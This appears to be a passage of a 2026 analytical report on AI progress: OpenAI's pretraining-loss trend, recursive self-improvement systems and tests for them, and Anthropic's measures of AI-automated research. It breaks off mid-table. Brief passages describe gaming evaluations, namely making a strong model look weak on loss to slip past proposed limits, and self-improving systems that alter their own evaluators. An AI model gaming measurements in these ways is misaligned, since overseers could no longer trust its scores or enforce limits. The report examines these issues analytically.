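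### OpenAI's record

OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Code is more predictable than ordinary writing, so the losses are well below those in the table above and aren't comparable with them. The main figures from Pachocki's post appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column shows each loss as the average probability (geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

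| Point on OpenAI's scale | Log-perplexity | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% |

These small improvements compound over a passage. For 100 tokens of typical code, the model at 0.76 assigns the correct text about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

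Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to the 13 public models on OpenAI's chart. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), their organization, METR, has since widened the estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to the range in the last row takes five or six months at the faster rate and roughly three years at the slower one.

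The loss fell unevenly over the period covered by the slow line. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 it fell by 0.08, about as much as the fitted line falls in the whole period before 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that it then changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception. The steady fall began with GPT-5.3, so the sevenfold figure mostly compares this rapid fall with the long plateau before it.

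The plateau may be partly an artifact of a change in tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI used a new one starting with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens, and each one is harder to predict. If a file goes from 1,000 tokens to 950 and the model predicts the file as well as before, the loss per token rises by about 5%. That would add roughly 0.05 to every loss after the change and hide an equal amount of progress, more than half of the fall that METR's line shows before 2026. The change came in 2024, so it can't have caused the fall that began in 2026, but it could make the contrast with the plateau look larger.

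The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. One of his objections is that recent models train on more code, so they would do better on a test made of code even if they hadn't improved in general. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Open-weight models provide some evidence against the objection about code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and found that the three sets of results were strongly correlated. But those models come from other companies. OpenAI could settle the matter for its own models by publishing their losses on ordinary prose.

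### Why the loss began to fall faster

OpenAI may simply have been catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that METR should have treated this as the default explanation. It was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it already had for a few larger training runs.

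Under the scaling law, the slope at a given loss is proportional to ln *g*, the logarithm of the yearly growth in effective compute. If OpenAI's pretraining had almost stalled, with effective compute growing only 1.3-fold a year, the slope would become seven times as steep if growth rose to 6.3-fold a year, which is below the industry's ordinary rate of 8.6-fold. If OpenAI had already been growing at that ordinary rate, the same change in slope would need growth of about 3.5-million-fold a year. The sevenfold figure is therefore much easier to explain as a recovery from a stall than as an acceleration from normal progress.

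The size of the total fall is also unremarkable. The effective compute needed to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 depends on the irreducible loss, which nobody knows for OpenAI's code. The table uses three possible values for the irreducible loss and an exponent of 0.093, which comes from other data and may not fit OpenAI's models.

| Irreducible loss | Compute needed from 0.91 to 0.76 | Compute needed from 0.76 to 0.68 |
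|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7-fold | 3-fold |
| 0.3 | 21-fold | 8-fold |
| 0.6 | 1,200-fold | 1,700-fold |

At a growth rate of 8.6-fold a year, effective compute would have risen about 1,900-fold in the three and a half years after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, enough for the first step in every row. By late 2026, OpenAI's loss was therefore roughly equal to, or even higher than, the loss a company that had never stalled might have reached.

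This doesn't prove the catch-up explanation. A company can recover from a stall and do faster research at the same time, and METR's separate estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is more direct evidence on whether AI contributed. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. If the newest models lie on the old scaling curve, more compute explains the fall in loss. If they lie well below it, OpenAI has found better methods or data, and the next question would be who or what found them.

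Anthropic's curve is a useful comparison because the company may not have had the same stall. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests, Techkoll reports, that this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This difference would be expected if much of OpenAI's change in slope was recovery from a stall. If Anthropic's loss did fall faster, that would still need another explanation. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, not their levels.

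### Improvements that don't lower the loss

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. The published losses are for base models, which haven't been through this stage, so they don't reflect the gains from it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. According to Pachocki, giving a model time to reason doesn't lower its loss either.

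As a result, loss and benchmark scores began improving faster at different times. Epoch AI found that three of its four benchmark measures rose faster once reasoning models arrived in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. The loss began to fall quickly in 2026, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor a similar index from METR shows a break in trend at that time.

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long series of tokens to solve a problem. Benchmarks generally let a model write as much as it needs, so the second ability can raise scores even when the loss has barely changed. The researchers think the balance between the two abilities has shifted over the history of OpenAI's models. They offer this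 as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports. One way to check it would be to test the same models without letting them write out any reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, their scores should show a break in early 2026.

Ivanov estimated how much of the improvement in ECI scores lower pretraining loss does not account for. The 19 open-weight models were reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its base model, adjusted for differences between tokenizers. Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best score of any open-weight reasoning model rose by 13.3 points a year, so improvement at a fixed loss was 52%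 as fast as improvement overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

This supports both sides of the argument about loss. The close fit suggests that loss is informative about models from the same period, but a model from 2026 is considerably better than one from 2025 with the same loss. The sample of nineteen models is small, and the estimate sometimes changed more when Ivanov used models from only one laboratory, though the error range around each such estimate still included 52%. It is also unclear whether the figure holds for closed models, whose developers may get more out of reinforcement learning.

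### Whether a loss can mark general intelligence

AGI would be hard to define by pretraining loss because someone would have to choose the threshold, though Pachocki's figures might suggest that general intelligence appears at a particular loss somewhere below 0.76. Once the threshold was chosen, the definition would be easy to apply, since a company could check whether it had reached the threshold with a single measurement.

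No one could have inferred from a loss of 0.76 alone that a model would produce new mathematics. OpenAI matched the loss to the results afterwards. In a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the axis. Pachocki's forecast for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 describes the capabilities only as transformative, so almost any impressive result could count as a success. If the forecast had named specific tasks, it would be a good test of how well loss can predict capabilities.

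The irreducible loss isn't a natural threshold either. A model that reached it would predict the text as well as possible, which is a much higher standard than matching a person. Nobody knows what the irreducible loss is, so nobody can tell whether 0.68 is most of the distance to it or only a small part.

An average loss also doesn't show which predictions improved. For example, a model might have an average loss of 0.76 on 100 tokens of code, including five hard tokens with a loss of 4 each. Reducing the loss on those five to 2 lowers the average to 0.66, and so does reducing the loss on each of the other 95 by about 0.1. In the first case, the model has learned something about the difficult decisions in the program. In the second, it may just have become better at guessing variable names and punctuation. The two resulting models would have the same average loss, but they probably wouldn't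 be equally useful in research.

Loss is also unsuitable for comparing companies' models unless the companies agree on the test text and correct for their tokenizers. Even then, a company could cheat by making a strong model look weak. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, as does *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Such a model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives zero probability to every token with that letter. A company could use a subtler method.

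These problems matter because Pachocki wants companies to use loss to set limits as well as to track progress. The post proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. Such a limit could work without marking where AGI begins, as long as it used a number that companies can check and that usually changes when models become more capable. Loss partly meets that requirement. Larsen and colleagues think a limit on loss would be worthwhile, though less so than other ways of slowing AI development. They note that Pachocki had already acknowledged four difficulties: comparing laboratories, connecting loss to evaluations that people can act on, accounting for progress outside pretraining, and not knowing the floor.

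Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the post that published the company's curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that reinforcement learning produces large gains that barely change the loss. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

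As a rough guide, if Ivanov's estimate applied to closed models, holding the loss constant would at most halve the speed of progress on the ECI. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because Ivanov's models came from companies that were free to improve their pretraining. Companies that couldn't do so could use the same researchers and computers for everything else.

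## Systems that rewrite their own code

In its most literal sense, recursive self-improvement means that a program changes itself in ways that make it better at changing itself. Since 2025, researchers have built many programs that meet the first part of this definition by changing themselves. Most edit the language model's harness, including its prompts, memory, tools and search strategy, and leave the model unchanged. A harness is ordinary code, so an agent can rewrite it and test the result without training a new model.

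Google's AlphaEvolve, one of two well-known forerunners that appeared in 2025, uses a language model to alter programs, scores the results automatically and keeps the best. Phil Schmid's post *Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that it found a way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49, and made a piece of code used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster. AI thus sped up the training of AI, but only slightly. If that code takes up 5% of the training time, making it 23% faster shortens training by about 1%.

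AlphaEvolve improves other programs, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It drops the Gödel machine's requirement for a proof and tests each rewrite on programming tasks instead. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that the system also keeps an archive of alternative versions that later rewrites can start from, so not every rewrite has to be an improvement.

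### AIDE²

Weco AI, which makes a research agent, announced a system called AIDE² on 14 July 2026, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). Weco published its full report, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in September. The system has two loops, one inside the other.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a score to improve. It edits the program, runs it, checks the score and repeats until it has spent a fixed dollar budget on model calls and computing. It then submits one solution, which AIDE² scores on private data the agent never sees. The agent's grade is its average private score on three kinds of task: training machine-learning models, writing algorithms for combinatorial puzzles, and improving the harnesses of other AI agents.

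In the outer loop of AIDE², a second agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best one. AIDE² grades the new version on the same tasks and keeps it only if it beats the old one. The budget is fixed, so a real improvement has to come from better research methods rather than more spending. The outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7, and the research agents used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

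The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites in eight days, and AIDE² accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and put its whole history into every prompt. The final agent, version 85, divided its effort among five strategies and read a short summary instead of the whole history. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times smaller than the starting agent's, depending on the benchmark, which left more of the budget for experiments.

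Seven accepted rewrites are weak evidence of progress, because a lucky score can make a useless change look good. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that a loop testing 99 useless changes would accept 4.2 of them on average. AIDE² accepted seven, four and two rewrites in its three complete runs, an average of 4.3. The calculation assumes independent random errors, which may not hold for AIDE², but it shows why the system needed testing on tasks that weren't used to choose the rewrites.

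Srikanth and colleagues used four outside benchmarks. The first three cover programming contests, machine-learning competitions and research codebases. The fourth covers weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the original tasks. The table gives each agent's average score with its standard error.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (contests) | MLE-Bench (competitions) | FML-Bench (research code) | WeatherBench 2 |
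|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.26 ± 0.21 |
| Version 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Version 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-tuned agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.40 ± 0.19 |

Version 85 clearly outperformed the starting agent, so its gains carried over to new tasks. Its lead over the human-tuned agent is clear only on ALE-Bench, where two years of human work had produced no measurable gain over the starting agent. The two agents tie on FML-Bench and differ by about one standard error on MLE-Bench. The weather result comes from one task run three times. Version 85 found the same kind of solution every time, and the human-tuned agent found a comparable one at most once.

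"Eight days against two years" is also misleading because the outer agent that wrote the improvements was the human-tuned agent itself, so the eight-day run built on the two years of work. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) say in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* that a system is not *self*-improving if one agent does the tasks and another improves that agent. By that standard, the main AIDE² run was not self-improvement, because the outer agent improved another agent and stayed the same throughout.

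### A test for recursion

Repeated optimization can produce a better agent without producing a better improver. To check whether the improver itself has got better, researchers can run what Chen, Zhu and Zheng call a swap test. They give an earlier and a later version of the improver the same starting system, tasks and compute, and see which finds improvements faster.

Suppose two systems, A and B, have each gone through five versions, and each system's own score has risen from 50% to 70%. Researchers then ask versions 1 and 5 of each system to improve a fresh copy of the original agent, which scored 50%.

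| System | Improver | Start | After 50 trials | After 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Version 1 | 50% | 53% | 56% |
| A | Version 5 | 50% | 57% | 62% |
| B | Version 1 | 50% | 53% | 56% |
| B | Version 5 | 50% | 53% | 56% |

System A passes because its version 5 does more in 50 trials than version 1 does in 100. System B fails, although it does the tasks just as well as System A.

The common starting point matters because some systems are easier to improve than others. Version 5 might make smaller gains on its own 70% agent because few were left, even if it had become a better improver. Likewise, an improver that hadn't changed could appear to speed up when it reached a stage where gains were easy. The record of a single run doesn't show whether a change in the rate of progress came from the improver or from the system it was improving.

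Weco ran a test of this kind in which version 47 and the human-tuned agent each took the outer role in three runs of 50 steps, all starting from version 47. The final grades averaged 0.780 with version 47 in the outer role and 0.782 with the human-tuned agent. Version 47 got near its final level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because three runs each are too few, and more would have cost too much. According to Noqta, Weco had written in July that "we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system".

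*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes another system that passed the swap test. The system can change its training data, its harness and its model's weights, and can revise its own rules for choosing among these changes. The revised improver added 7.2 points and the original 4.9, starting from the same system with the same budget. Liu and colleagues report totals of 26.2 and 20.7 after five rounds, and note that the resources used to revise the improver were counted separately. The gains shrank with each round with both improvers, so MetaRSI became better at improving itself but its progress did not accelerate. Evidence of acceleration would require the improver's advantage to keep growing over a series of swap tests.

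### How often researchers run the test

Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers. Of these, 393 are about improving a system's behaviour in use, 340 about training, 318 about evaluators and 139 about automating research. The other 60 cover theory, limits and safety. Closed loops, which run without human review, are rare in every category.

Liu and colleagues classify work in the field by what changes, from a single answer to the improver itself, and by where the feedback comes from. They stress that a series of increasingly strong agents is not evidence that the improver has become stronger, and use AIDE² as an example.

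Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 52 of them, the loop changes part of the system that runs it, while in 13 it improves something else. Only 20 ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results independently, so many of the reported gains could come from a single lucky run.

Of the 90 studies, 26 claim a better improver, and 23 of those make some relevant comparison. But only four compare an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with equal budgets. The later improver won in three of them, including MetaRSI, and the fourth had mixed results. An AI assistant did the first round of coding for this census, and people who checked a random sample found that it had overstated the studies' rigor. A separate coder reviewed the improver comparisons, so the figure of four is more reliable.

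In a September survey also called *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that some systems have, in limited settings, improved how they produce updates, but that none has shown reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### The limits of a fixed evaluator

All these loops need an evaluator to decide which changes to keep, usually a fixed test outside the system's control. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything the test can distinguish. Public benchmarks saturate in the same way, but here saturation leaves no basis for selecting a better version.

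Noise makes scores unreliable guides to improvement well before that point. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that if each score has a typical random error of one point, testing 99 useless changes raises the best score by about 2.5 points on average. As real improvements get smaller, they become harder to tell from luck.

A fixed test also limits the loop to work that is easy to check. Tan and colleagues counted 55 closed loops in 22 fields. In 53 of them, the check was a program, a known answer, a simulation or the reproduction of a published result. They found none in economics, history or philosophy, although models know these subjects about as well as some in which loops have worked. These three fields lack an automatic way to recognize a better answer.

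Letting a model judge its own work is a poor substitute for outside feedback. Chen, Wang and Qu describe an experiment in which models criticized and revised their answers for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information per round fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded their existing answers. A single outside check in the third round led them to add new information again.

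In *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), University of Cambridge researchers and their collaborators propose improving the evaluator along with the agent. In their Red Queen Gödel Machine, the evaluators are also agents that evolve, and better ones replace the old ones at checkpoints. To keep the evaluators from just becoming more lenient, the system checks each replacement against fixed answers or human labels. This raises the limit but doesn't remove it, because the evaluators can still only be as good as those labels can show.

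Some other systems can change their own evaluators. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 14 studies of such systems, eight of which report no fixed reference for those changes. Without one, a rising score may mean only that the evaluation has become easier. Schmid argues that true recursion requires a system to make its own test harder without learning to cheat it, and that no public system does this. The swap test doesn't require this, and MetaRSI passed it with an evaluator it couldn't change.

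One system detected that its evaluator was failing. Chen, Wang and Qu report that A-Evolve-Training ran four rounds of further training on a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks with no human involved, although people had chosen the goal and the range of changes it could try. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching new highs while results on the outside target did not improve. The system began to treat a high internal score as a warning, and finished eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard.

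### Whether these results appear in frontier trends

None of these results explains a visible change in the capability trends of the leading models. Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index began growing faster in 2024, before AlphaEvolve or the Darwin Gödel Machine appeared. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster around February 2026, months before AIDE². Companies may have used similar systems earlier without publishing them, but a better harness couldn't have lowered pretraining loss, because it is measured on the base model alone.

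An agent can raise its benchmark scores by rewriting its own harness. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent that rewrote its harness without seeing benchmark results improved from 65.2% to 73.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with its model unchanged. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 82.0% to 77.2%. The best models already score in the low nineties on GPQA Diamond, so the gain brought a weaker system closer to the frontier but did not advance the frontier itself.

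The gain may also shrink as models get stronger. On ALE-Bench, Srikanth and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with version 85 of the agent, beating the much stronger Claude Fable 5, which scored 1796 with the starting version. On MLE-Bench, however, Fable 5 scored about the same with both versions.

Loops that improve training could affect the frontier more directly. Schmid describes one by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent ran about 700 experiments on a small language model and found about 20 changes that transferred. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a speed-up of 12%. If algorithms improve 2.1-fold to 2.8-fold a year, as estimates of past progress suggest, this speed-up equals six to eight weeks of ordinary progress. But the result comes from a very small model, and the experiments did not make the agent better at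 research. To steepen the frontier trend, a loop would have to find gains that hold at full scale, and keep finding them faster than researchers already do.

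## How much of AI research AI now does: Anthropic's internal measures

Most self-improving systems in the research literature are small. AI companies are automating their own research on a much larger scale, and outsiders know about it mainly from what the companies choose to publish. Anthropic released a first set of figures about its model Claude in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. In September it added a rating of how much of its research Claude leads, and in the autumn its stock-market listing documents gave newer figures for code.

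The figures cover three quantities that are easy to confuse. The automated share is the share of the work that AI does. Output is the amount of work each person produces. Uplift is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. If a programmer has Claude write a function, the automated share goes up, but there is no uplift if checking the function takes as long as writing it by hand would have.

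| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by Claude | Over 80% (May 2026) | Over 90% (September 2026) |
| Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times (second quarter of 2026) | Over 45 times (third quarter of 2026) |
| Staff estimates of their output, compared with having no AI | 4 times (March 2026) | |
| Speed-up of a small model's training code | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |
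| Claude's next research step judged better than the researcher's | 51% (November 2025 model) | 64% (April 2026 model) |
| Research and development work that Claude leads | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

### Code

Before Anthropic released its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged into its codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. That count is cautious, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote, and the remainder includes code that other programs generated automatically. The amended listing document, quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), puts the share at over 90% for September. Anthropic's leaders had already been using 90% for a broader count that included scripts and experimental code, so some of the rise may reflect a difference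 in what the company counted.

The amount of code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and then began to rise. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. (The June report elsewhere gives the baseline for this figure as 2021 to 2025, which would make the rise since 2024 somewhat larger.) In the third quarter, the average was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

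A high share doesn't mean that people have stopped writing code. If engineers still wrote as much code as they did in 2024 and Claude wrote the rest, an eightfold rise in output would put Claude's share at 87.5%, and a 45-fold rise would put it at 98%. The share is also close to its maximum, so, like a score on a saturated benchmark, it has little room to rise. Output per engineer rose more than fivefold between the second and third quarters, while the reported share moved by about ten percentage points.

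Lines of code measure only quantity, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Its staff don't fully agree about quality, but many thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Anthropic also found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This is good evidence that Claude can find mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often Claude makes them.

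Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had not assigned anyone to spend four years on them, so they were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

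### From lines of code to uplift

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated how much uplift an eightfold rise in code implies. (Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.) The simplest version treats research output as a product of code and everything else that researchers do, such as thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues:

research = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

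Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa puts at about half. If AI multiplies the amount of code researchers produce by 8 but doesn't help with their other work, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

This formula assumes that code can replace other work to a moderate degree. Kwa also tried a more general model with an adjustable elasticity of substitution, σ, which is low when each kind of work is of little use without the other and high when one can easily take the other's place. If *g* is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding, *M* is the rise in code output and *U* is the uplift, then:

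*U* = (β*g*^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1)) and *M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1)

For an eightfold rise in code, the uplift hardly depends on σ. If σ is low, researchers would have moved much of their time from coding to other work, so an eightfold rise would have required AI to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. If σ is high, they would have moved time into coding, and a speed-up of about five times would have been enough. But extra code is worth less when σ is low, and this almost cancels the effect of the larger speed-up when *M* is near e², or 7.4.

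They don't cancel at 45. The table applies the same equations to both of Anthropic's figures.

| Elasticity of substitution | Uplift if code rises 8-fold | Uplift if code rises 45-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 |

The newer figure therefore gives a much vaguer estimate. The 3.7 in the first row would also require AI to make an hour of coding about 550 times as productive, which is hard to believe. Either the uplift is higher than 3.7 or many of the extra lines are worth very little.

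Kwa takes the second possibility seriously even for the eightfold rise. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they were allowed to use AI. If Claude needs 1.83 times as many lines as a person for the same function, an eightfold rise in lines is only a 4.4-fold rise in useful code, and the simple estimate of the uplift falls from 2.83 to about 2. Researchers may also be producing tools and charts that they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. But the calculation leaves out any speedup from AI in work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate for the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5, and it would fall below 2 only if a large amount of the code were verbose or barely useful.

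### What staff say about their own productivity

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how their output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI models. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the work that people do only because AI has made it easy. But respondents still had to imagine doing their current jobs without AI, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower than they said.

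People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They used weaker models than Anthropic's staff have now, and many had little experience with them, so the result is better evidence about the reliability of self-reports than about uplift in 2026. In a later survey, METR (2026), people estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they had the earlier experiment in mind.

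METR had already criticized a different Anthropic survey. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used staff answers about Claude Opus 4.6 to help argue that the model posed very little risk of automating research and development. In May, METR's review concluded that the survey was weak evidence because the sample was too small, the questions were poorly framed and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

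The March poll was larger and concerned a later model, so it may not have all these faults. But it also relied on people to judge their own productivity, which is hard to do accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends having an outside party conduct the interviews and giving the most weight to employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means.

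### Running experiments and choosing the next step

Anthropic gives each new model the same test of experimental work. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

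The test is useful for comparing models because the starting code and the checks don't change. The multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Many engineers have already worked on the code that a company uses to train its largest models. The comparison also covers only one working day of human work, and a person with a month would probably achieve more than a fourfold speed-up.

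A second experiment left more of the work to Claude. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed their own experiments and reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

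Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic searched real research sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when a researcher took a detour that turned out badly, and found 129. It showed Claude each session up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred Opus 4.5's proposal in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. The difference of 13 percentage points is about twice its standard error if the two results are treated as independent samples of 129, so it is probably not due to chance.

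Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so neither percentage shows that Claude has better judgement than the company's researchers. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the first set and 20% of the second, it would beat the researchers overall only if they had gone wrong in more than about two-thirds of their decisions. The second set also shows that the judge doesn't simply prefer whatever another Claude wrote, though it could still favour Claude in closer cases.

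Anthropic also uses a Claude judge to measure how often Claude succeeds in programming sessions. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. Better models would raise this figure, but so would engineers trusting Claude more and checking its work less closely.

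### What it means for Claude to lead

The September figure comes closest to measuring how much of research as a whole is automated. It uses the 0-to-5 scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides the work of a leading AI company into more than 60 tasks, such as monitoring training runs, and rates how automated each one is. At 3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At 4, "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI described its own ratings as quite subjective.

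Anthropic reports in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating. Huamani (2026) adds in the Associated Press report *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude collaborated on about 90% of the work. The two figures total more than 100%, so the 90% must include work that Claude led.

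Counting only the tasks above a threshold can make a modest change look dramatic. Suppose the work consists of 100 equally important tasks, and in February one is rated 4, 89 are rated 3 and ten are rated 2. If 25 tasks move from 3 to 4 by August, the share that Claude leads rises from 1% to 26%, but the average rating rises only from 2.91 to 3.16. The threshold can also hide progress. Claude led almost none of the work in February, yet Anthropic's engineers were already merging several times as much code as in 2024.

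The result also depends on which tasks are listed and the weight given to each. Deciding which model to train next may matter more than dozens of routine tasks. Epoch AI points out that some tasks could disappear, since AI researchers might not need to write memos for one another. A Claude model used as the rater may rate Claude too highly, or may miss guidance that a researcher gave outside the recorded session. A constant bias of this kind would distort the 26% figure more than the direction of the change since February.

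Even if Claude does lead a quarter of the work, that is well short of RSI in Favaro and Clark's strict sense, because at level 4, people still decide what to ask for and whether to accept the answer.

### What an outsider would want to know

In March 2026, before Anthropic released any of these figures, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 indicators of how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has. It argues that companies should report several together, because each has weaknesses that others can make up for. The table lists six that would help interpret Anthropic's figures.

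| Indicator | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
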